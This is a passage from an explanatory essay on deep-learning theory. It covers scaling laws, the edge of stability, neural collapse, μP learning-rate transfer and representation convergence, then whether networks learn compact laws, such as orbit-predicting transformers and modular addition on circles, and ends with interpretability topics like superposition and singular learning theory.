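| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The measured learning curves agree with both predictions. The theory also implies that the curves for different context lengths should fall on a single curve after rescaling, as Widom's magnetic data did. They roughly do, which the scaling law alone would not have suggested.

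By the four tests, this is probably the best explanation of a scaling exponent so far, but it has important limits. Nobody can count every possible long context, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from trained networks, though networks of different designs gave nearly the same value. Their experiments reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens. They consider only networks limited by a shortage of data, and they assume that these networks quickly learn to use whatever context is within reach, which they expect to be false for shallow networks.

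Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents do not depend on the details of the data at all. They propose

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is the training time, adjusted for the learning rate, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. The 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities. The 1/m comes from crowding, and the 1/ℓ from layers that average out one another's errors. The number of weights is proportional to m²ℓ, so if width and depth grow together, the loss due to size falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to the Chinchilla value.

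The formula fits three published families of models fairly well. But Liu and Gore fitted the coefficients and the floor, and they describe fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

Both groups borrow the idea of universality from critical points, but in Cagnetta's theory many network designs share an exponent if they learn from the same text, whereas in Liu and Gore's different texts lead to the same exponents. The two theories do not directly contradict each other, because Cagnetta's networks have a limited supply of text while Liu and Gore assume that nearly every training step uses new text. The floor L₀ may also account for part of the difference, since Liu and Gore subtract it and Cagnetta and colleagues fit plain power laws. A good test would be to train the same large model on plentiful text from two sources with very different values of β and γ.

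*Coupled Scaling* (2026) offers another framework, and cites work on whether the exponents depend on the training algorithm. After nine years, still no theory can reliably predict the exponents for a realistic large model from measurements of a dataset and a network design. The coefficients and the floor are even harder to predict. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the exponents from first principles a decisive test of any theory of scaling.

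### The edge of stability

Suppose that the loss near a minimum is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum in one direction and λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x′ = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If λ is less than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, and x shrinks towards zero. If λ is greater than 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With η = 0.01, for example, the threshold is 200. At λ = 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9. At λ = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large as it was.

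The sharpness of a network is the value of λ in its most sharply curved direction. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several networks on image data, using the whole dataset at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that level. When they changed the learning rate η, the plateau moved to the new value of 2/η. They called this the edge of stability.

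The calculation above gives the threshold, including the 2, without any fitting. But it also predicts that training diverges once the sharpness passes the threshold. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls it remarkable that this does not happen.

Damian and colleagues gave a general account of the reason in 2022, which they called self-stabilization. A simple version needs only two directions. Let the sharpness S depend on a second coordinate y, so that the loss is ½S(y)x². Then:

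1. When S is slightly above 2/η, x flips back and forth and grows.
2. The gradient in the y direction is ½S′(y)x². It contains x², so the flips do not cancel, and each step moves y by −½ηS′(y)x².
3. This changes S by about −½η(S′(y))²x². The change is never positive, so the oscillations push the sharpness down.
4. When S falls below 2/η, x shrinks again and the downward push fades.

The quadratic approximation misses this because it treats S as constant. S′ is a third derivative of the loss.

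In 2025 Cohen and colleagues separated the path of the weights into a smooth average, the central flow, and oscillations around it. For several training algorithms, the predicted paths closely matched those of real networks. This passes the fourth test, since no one could predict where the weights will go from the number 2/η alone. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* has since derived the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, for losses shaped like a very steep valley.

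The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, but in real training the sharpness overshoots this value and oscillates before settling. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces this by giving the size of the oscillations its own equation, so that they respond to the sharpness with a delay. Its oscillations still differ somewhat from the real ones. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (November 2026) aims to combine several of these models.

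This explains why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear function φ, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The theory does not yet fully cover training on small random batches of data, which is how engineers usually train networks. It is also unclear why flatter regions of the loss sometimes give networks that do better on new data.

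### Neural collapse

In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a pattern they named neural collapse, which occurs in networks that sort inputs into classes, such as types of animal. Near the end of training, the activations in the last hidden layer fall into tight clusters, one for each class. The centres of the clusters are all the same distance apart, so three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.

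The angles between the centres follow from symmetry. Measure the C centres from their common average, and scale them to length 1. They then add up to zero, so the square of their sum is also zero. If c is the cosine of the angle between any two of them,

C + C(C − 1)c = 0

which gives c = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes the angle is about 96°.

Theorists derived the symmetrical arrangement within about a year. The first derivation that *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites dates from November 2020, and a fuller one followed in 2021. The theorists treated the final activations as free variables, as if training could place them anywhere, with a penalty that grows with their size. The arrangement that minimizes the loss plus this penalty is the one Papyan and his colleagues found. The derivation requires the usual classification loss and a little weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly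 at each step. Roughly, spreading the centres evenly separates the classes as well as possible without large weights, and variation within a class only makes separation harder.

This derivation has no free constants, but its main assumption, that the final activations are free variables, is false. In a real network they depend on the input and on all the earlier layers. The free-variable model also cannot describe those earlier layers, where the classes separate gradually. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) gives the first proof that starts from the training of the whole network. The proof shows that the clusters become tight in certain deep networks that have a wide first layer and end in at least two linear layers. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) gives conditions under which training leads to tight clusters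 in another kind of network, if the classes are well separated in the data.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

Engineers have to choose a learning rate before training, and testing many on a very large network is too expensive. They would like to find the best one on a small network and reuse it on the large one. With ordinary settings this fails, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

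Infinite-width theory explains some regularities of neural networks by studying networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. The result depends on how theorists scale the weights as the width grows. Some scalings give a "lazy" network, in which each weight hardly moves and the internal features stay as they were at the start. Others give a "rich" network, whose features change during training. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that every scaling that doesn't make the network diverge or stop learning leads to one of these two limits. Real networks need to learn features, so the rich limit is usually more useful.

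The scaling for the rich limit is the maximal update parametrization, or μP. Its rule for hidden layers is easy to derive for Adam, a common training algorithm that moves each weight by roughly η at a time:

1. A neuron adds up d inputs, where d is the width of the layer before it.
2. Training moves the d weights in a coordinated way, so their effects add up and the neuron's total changes by about ηd.
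3. To keep this change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/d.

A learning rate of 0.01 at width 256 should therefore become 0.000625 at width 4,096. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have tested μP on language models with up to 10 billion weights.

Unlike Balmer's formula, learning rate transfer came out of a theory. Yang and Hu chose μP because it preserved feature learning, and the transfer of learning rates was a further benefit. But they had not proved that the best learning rate converges as width grows. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proved this four years later for linear networks.

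*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains that transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles faster than performance does as networks get wider. Otherwise, a network large enough to give the right learning rate would already perform nearly as well as the one the engineer wanted to train. In practice, transfer works well at modest widths, for reasons that theorists have only partly worked out.

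There are also cases where μP's assumptions look doubtful or transfer fails:

- *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a large study that questioned the assumption in step 2. It led to a different scaling that works at least as well.
- The same paper found no transfer in nGPT, a language model design that keeps its weight vectors at a fixed length, until its authors changed the scaling.
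- Researchers disagree about whether learning rates also transfer between networks of different depths.
- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly early in training, and that engineers need to adjust weight decay to extend it.

### Similar representations in different networks

Networks with different designs or different random starting weights often seem to represent their inputs in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of vision models. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Other researchers found that image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

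How similar two representations are depends on what one compares. One test is whether two networks give each input the same nearest neighbours, for instance whether a picture of a cat and its caption are both closest to other cats. Other tests compare the distances between inputs or the shape of the whole set.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual scores of similarity between networks rise with the networks' width and depth, even when the true similarity does not. A deeper network, for example, has more layers to compare, so the best match between two networks is likely to be closer by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to measure the score that chance alone would give. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall shape disappeared. Inputs still had similar neighbours across networks, but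 the distances between those neighbours did not match.

Seven months later, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the pattern of relationships from the distances. In its tests, the relationships converged across the whole set of inputs as well as among neighbours, while the distances converged much less. So Gröger and colleagues were right that distances agree poorly, but convergence may extend further than they thought.

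Theorists can derive convergence for deep linear networks and for networks with random features, but not for the models Huh compared. It is too early to judge these derivations by the four tests, because researchers do not yet agree on exactly what needs explaining.

### Averages, not computations

| Regularity | Found | Explanation so far | Gap in years | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | 2017 | several rivals | 9 so far | exponents and coefficients in advance |
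| Neural collapse | 2020 | 2020–21, with free activations | about 1 | a proof for ordinary networks |
| Plateau at 2/η | 2021 | 2022, self-stabilization | 1 | why the sharpness rises |
| Learning-rate transfer | 2021 | 2025, linear networks only | 5 so far | nonlinear networks, longer training |
| Similar representations | 2024 | special cases only | 2 so far | an agreed measure of similarity |

The two gaps of about a year are short partly because these explanations are incomplete. Unlike Bohr, theorists also already knew the equations that networks follow and could check a new idea in an afternoon. The mathematics was mostly standard, since deriving self-stabilization takes one more term in a Taylor series and neural collapse is the solution to a minimization problem.

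The successful explanations also concern coarse quantities. Sharpness summarises the curvature of the loss over billions of weights in a single number, and neural collapse describes the average position of each class. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed theory is mainly about such aggregates. Two networks trained with the same learning rate, one to recognise ten breeds of dog and the other ten handwritten digits, can have the same sharpness plateau at 2/η and the same 96° angles between class averages. The plateau and the angles therefore don't explain how the first network distinguishes a beagle from a basset hound.

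Scaling laws average over even more. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial task made of 500 separate problems, some much more common than others. As they enlarged the network or its training data, the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. But on each problem, the network failed up to a certain size and then succeeded quite suddenly. No one could have inferred from the smooth curve which problems a given network had learned, or how it solved them.

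## Does a network that predicts well contain a simple law?

Balmer's formula has a short explanation because hydrogen atoms follow a short law. A trained neural network might also predict by a compact rule, or it might use thousands of rules of thumb that each cover a few cases. In the second case, nobody could find a simple law inside the network, even with a perfect formalism. To study this, researchers can generate data from a known law, train a network on the data, and check whether the network has learned the law.

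### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the design behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens, for a total of 20 billion tokens. The network had 109 million weights and learned to predict the next position.

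When the network predicted the planet's position one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

In Newton's mechanics, what happens next depends on the state of the system, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to test whether the network relied on this state. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another.

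The probe is easiest to understand in another of their experiments, where an agent moves along a row of five squares. A network trained on lists of moves learns to predict legal next moves. Starting from the first square, "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to the second. The probe works like this:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network briefly on 100 lists of moves, each paired with the label of the square where it ends.
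3. Let the network predict the labels for other lists.
4. Repeat this 100 times with new random labels.

If the network tracks the square, two lists that end on the same square should always get the same label, and lists that end on different squares should often get different labels. The probe scores each property separately, and a perfect score is 1. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

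For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues replaced the random labels with simple functions of Newton's state. They compared the network with an "oracle", a small model that receives the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

They also trained the network on the force itself. When they supplied 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 simulated systems and took five samples of its predictions. For each sample they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², but the search found:

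| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five do not even contain the distance. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

The network probably doesn't use any of these formulas. A search of this kind always returns a formula, and the formula will be strange if the predictions don't follow a simple one. The better evidence is that the formulas differ from sample to sample and none resembles Newton's law.

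One could object that the task was unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path hardly depends on that mass, so positions alone cannot determine it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two known forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the search then gave a simpler formula, m₁/e^r, that was still wrong. The oracle still had an easier job, because it received the right variables and only had to relate them to the force.

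A low score on the probe also doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of the board game Othello, and it scored no better on the probe than one that started from random weights. Yet after further training, it could tell which colour had more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other network. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. It had apparently learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

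### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed, and first blamed the bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so at first the network treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear estimate of a planet's x coordinate accounted for 86 percent of the variation (R² = 0.86), which leaves a typical error of 37 percent of the coordinate's spread. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that without accurate distances, a network cannot work out a force that depends on distance.

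They tested possible remedies on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line. The shortfall, 1 − R², grew as the number of bins to the power 1.33 and fell as the number of training tokens to the power 1.15. Using 64 bins instead of 1,024 should therefore make the shortfall about 40 times smaller, but coarser bins also make the predictions less precise.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with the coordinates themselves. To predict many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors now grew until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted better than the best network with bins at every dataset size they tried. Without noise, it could do worse when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa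 and colleagues had preferred bins.

The last change was to the context, the number of past positions the network can use. In Newton's mechanics two are enough if the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose that a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where the acceleration at distance r is 1/r². The time step is 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' data. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago, then

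next position ≈ (2, 0) − (0.9801, −0.1987) + 0.04 × (−1, 0) = (0.9799, 0.1987)

The exact answer is (0.9801, 0.1987). Leaving out the acceleration would make the error about 300 times larger, so a network given only two positions needs something like the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

Liu and colleagues searched the activations for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation. The arrow that Pauli used for hydrogen gives the orientation.

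| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves errors ten times as large as an R² of 0.999 does. The network with the longer context made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two. The better predictor had therefore learned something closer to Kepler's laws than to Newton's.

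In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu argues that several internal models can do equally well when a network has only one task. Newton faced the same difficulty with rival ways of calculating orbits. Liu suggests training networks on more varied tasks, because fitting ellipses would fail for chaotic motion.

These results only partly answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues fixed the Sun's mass and left out the planet's, so the force in their setup depends only on the planet's position and is easier to learn. They also chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law. According to Vafa and colleagues, an earlier group recovered the law of gravitation from a different kind of network, but only by building Newton's laws of motion into the network's design.

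### What a linear probe can show

The R² values in the table come from linear probes. A linear probe takes the activations a₁, …, aₙ and looks for fixed numbers w₁, …, wₙ and c that make

w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + c

as close as possible to a chosen quantity. If the estimate is also accurate for new inputs, the activations contain the quantity in a form that is easy for later layers to use.

This does not show that later layers use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge direction. Liu and colleagues relied on probes alone, so their claim that one network computes forces and the other fits ellipses is plausible but not fully established.

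A low R² is even harder to interpret. Suppose that two activations are the cosine and sine of an hour's angle on a clock face. Together they determine the hour exactly, but the best linear probe for the hour, numbered 0 to 11, has an R² of only 0.63, because the numbers jump from 11 back to 0. The original orbit network must likewise have represented positions in some form that the linear probe mostly missed, since it predicted them very precisely.

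Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An astronomer in 1650 might have probed the two-position network for Kepler's magnetic push and would probably have found a fairly high R², since that push, like gravity, weakens with distance. The result of probing an Othello network depends on whether researchers label the pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. The inductive bias probe avoids that problem because it uses only the network's behaviour, but researchers still have to propose a state to test.

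### Addition on a clock

The best-understood example of a simple method inside a network comes from arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it failed on the others until about pass 10,000, when it quite suddenly began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

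Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers on circles and adds their angles. An ordinary clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, shows how this works:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. For 10 the angle is 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. For 3 it is 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. Combine them with the rules of trigonometry:

   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.87

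   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. The third step is to score each possible answer c by cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c, which equals cos(a + b − c) and is largest for the correct answer.

With only one circle, wrong answers close to the right one score almost as well. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer would score 99.8 percent as high as the right one. The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers advance by different angles, and adds up the scores. On the clock, a second circle with 150° per hour gives:

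| Answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now scores only half as much as the right one. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five circles.

The evidence for this includes interventions as well as probes. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70 percent. Using the same method, they found that the trigonometric part of the network grew steadily between passes 1,400 and 9,400, even though performance on new pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

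This is a good explanation by the four tests, although the theory doesn't predict which five frequencies a network will use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such frequencies emerge in a two-layer network and compares the process to a lottery among the random starting weights.

### Disagreements about the method

Other researchers soon found complications. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed a transformer's attention, the step that combines information from different inputs, so that it could no longer multiply two inputs together. The network still learned to add, but it seemed to take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and use the midpoint's direction, a method the researchers named Pizza. This method has trouble with opposite numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and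 so do 2 and 8, although the sums are different. When the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in this network's outputs, and the Clock formula for only 75 percent.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that, after the attention step, the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped pattern of midpoints as the Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not occur naturally.

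In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one general strategy, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. The only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each frequency narrows down the answer as each remainder does here, though only approximately. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only as the logarithm of the modulus (113 in Nanda's case), and their experiments support this.

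So specialists agree that the numbers lie on circles but still dispute what the network does next. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity and notes that they contradict neural collapse, which would spread 113 classes over 112 dimensions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds the same products of sines and cosines in networks that generate an image of the answer.

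The method did not extend to other tasks as easily as people had hoped. One group proposed a general version that would also cover reordering a list, but another group found a different method in networks trained on that task.

Multiplication also seemed to be an exception until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026). Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on multiplication use all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen instead listed the numbers as powers of 3. For example, the powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 after division by 7. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their places in this list, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth entry, which is 5, the same remainder that 12 leaves.

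In Nguyen's network, which multiplied modulo 113, none of the 512 neurons had a single clear frequency when the numbers were in their usual order. In the new order, 496 of them did, because the network was using modular addition to multiply. Number theorists have used this reordering for two centuries, so the mathematics already existed, but someone had to choose the right variable, as with Rydberg's wave numbers.

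### Large language models

Among the small networks, the addition networks contain a compact method, and Liu and colleagues' orbit networks probably do too, but nobody has found one in Vafa and colleagues' original network. Accurate prediction alone did not show which networks had such a method. Modest changes to the context or the attention step seemed to change what a network learned.

The evidence is thinner in large language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion weights add numbers below 100. The models seem to represent a number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum and replaced its activations for the first number with values from the helix formula for a different number. This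 shifted the model towards the new answer 86 percent as strongly as the real activations did, compared with 74 percent for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. But the helix did worse than the summary for multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied arithmetic in the same three models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise a simple pattern. Both accounts could be partly right. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in the same model, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

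Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading models of 2025 the coordinates of simulated planets and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. The models mostly predicted the other values badly. This is weak evidence about current models, because they are much more capable and because a model that has learned Newton's law can still fail to identify it from ten unlabelled numbers.

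If Liu is right that varied tasks favour general laws, language models should contain more of them than the orbit networks do, because they train on text on a very wide range of subjects. Nobody can yet test this the way Vafa and colleagues tested the orbit network. They could build an oracle because they knew the masses, positions and velocities behind every orbit, but no one can write down a similar list for ordinary text.

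## Do neural network internals await a missing formalism?

Some people think explaining what a language model computes will take new mathematics. Others think that existing mathematics is enough, that the explanation is in the training data, that no short explanation exists, or that we can manage without one.

### A theory from known mathematics

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is already emerging, and much of their evidence uses mathematics that physicists have had for a long time. One example is the deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinear function φ. The smallest version has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. If the correct multiplier is s, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and with very small training steps the weights change at the rates

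da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

It follows that a² and b² grow at the same rate, so a² − b² never changes. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product p = ab obeys

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

If the network's multiplier p starts at 0.001, it reaches half the correct multiplier s at time 1.04 when s = 4, but at time 3.45 when s = 1. By the time the network has half learned the strong pattern (s = 4), it would have learned less than 1 percent of the weak one (s = 1). A network with a single weight obeys dp/dt = s − p and, starting from zero, half learns either pattern at time 0.69. Adding a layer therefore makes the network learn strong patterns first. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that some larger linear networks split into many independent copies of this problem. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler things first.

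The constant a² − b² comes from a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves ab the same. Simon and colleagues relate it to Noether's theorem of 1918, which connects symmetries to conserved quantities in physics. Similar quantities exist in nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues also report that many theorists believe a real network approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Nobody has proved this or stated it precisely.

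They also support their case with history. Kepler, Boyle and Planck found laws that people only later derived from deeper principles, and scaling laws may be at the same stage. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds the research, Simon says that the gas laws helped people guess that gases are made of molecules, and that working in the other direction would have been much harder. He expects the separate results to join into something like a comprehensive theory within about a decade. But we can't tell how often such laws get explained from a list of those that were, because it leaves out unexplained ones like the Titius–Bode rule.

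Their other precedent is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, 112 years later. He thought heat was an indestructible fluid, which Rudolf Clausius corrected in 1850, after 138 years. Carnot's main result survived. The efficiency of an ideal engine depends only on the absolute temperatures T₁ and T₂ at which it takes in and releases heat, and in modern form it is

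1 − T₂/T₁

For steam at 100 °C and cold water at 20 °C, this is 21 percent. Newcomen's engines managed about 1 percent at best.

A theory can be valuable even if it arrives long after the technology. But Carnot's limit applies to every heat engine, so it can't describe how the valves of a particular engine work. Critics of learning mechanics similarly object that the theory does not try to recover the algorithms that any particular network has learned, so it could succeed completely and leave network internals unexplained. They also say that it has few practical uses, and that engineers could have found the best of these, the rule for transferring learning rates, by experiment or with a much simpler calculation.

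Simon and colleagues mostly agree about the scope. They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, which they leave to mechanistic interpretability. They are more optimistic about its uses, such as better training algorithms and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

### What is a feature?

People who think that network internals need new concepts usually point to features. Calling a feature a property of the input that a network represents internally leaves open what counts as representing something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if

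- they carry information about it;
- removing that information makes the network worse at its task;
- inserting the information where it is false makes the network treat the input as if it had the property.

Researchers can use these conditions to check a feature that someone has proposed, but not to decide which features to propose.

Superposition makes this harder. Suppose that a layer has m dimensions and represents n features, where n is larger than m. Give each feature a direction dᵢ of length 1 and a strength xᵢ. The activations are then

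h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ

A later layer can read off x₁ by calculating h · d₁. This gives x₁ plus interference from the other features, because their directions are not exactly at right angles to d₁. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1. Five other features with a strength of 1 would cause interference of about 0.22, and fifty would cause about 0.71. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

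The most popular way to look for features is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the original network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using as few as possible at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, the model did only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

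Searching for a dictionary that uses few directions at a time can also produce odd features. Suppose a model represents "begins with e" and "elephant" separately, so that the word "elephant" activates both. A dictionary with "elephant" and "begins with e, except elephant" would need only one direction for any word. The search favors this dictionary. Few people would call it a better description, but without a formal definition of a feature, we can't say it is wrong.

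Sharkey and colleagues consider the nature of features one of the most significant open questions in the field, but they add that even confused concepts can be useful. The history of genetics supports this second point, since Alfred Sturtevant mapped the positions of genes on a chromosome in 1913, forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* argues for a larger effort by analogy with algebraic topology, in which simple ideas about holes in shapes became powerful tools only after mathematicians had worked through many tedious definitions. One reader replied that existing mathematics may be enough, since an influential framework for transformers uses only tensor algebra. The author answered that new theorems about old objects are also new mathematics, so the dispute is partly about what counts as new mathematics. The delta function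 needed a new kind of object, while the prime number theorem mostly needed a new argument, and it is not obvious which of the two is needed to explain features in neural networks.

### Singular learning theory

There are already several attempts to describe network internals formally. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how many nearby settings of the weights work about as well as the trained ones. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithm. The power λ is the local learning coefficient. Here are three cases with two weights:

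| Loss near the minimum | V(ε) is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | ε | 1 |
| a² | √ε | ½ |
| a²b² | √ε × ln(1/ε) | ½ |

The data determine both weights in the first case but leave b free in the second. Apart from a factor of ½, the third case is the two-weight linear network when the correct multiplier is zero. It has two weights but is only as complex as a model with one. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives the general rule that λ is d/2 when the data determine all d weights, and that each free direction lowers λ.

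According to *Patterning* (2026), λ also determines which of two algorithms with equal loss a Bayesian learner prefers. With n training examples, the odds in favour of the simpler one grow roughly as n raised to the difference in λ. If the difference is 1, a million examples give odds of about a million to one. But engineers do not train networks by Bayesian updating, so it is uncertain how far this applies in practice.

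The coefficient has been useful in practice. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers used refined versions to follow attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words, as they specialised during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the coefficient can distinguish networks with similar training losses. But a single number for complexity does not identify the algorithm a network uses, and in a large language model researchers rarely have an independently known mechanism to compare it with.

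### Causal abstraction

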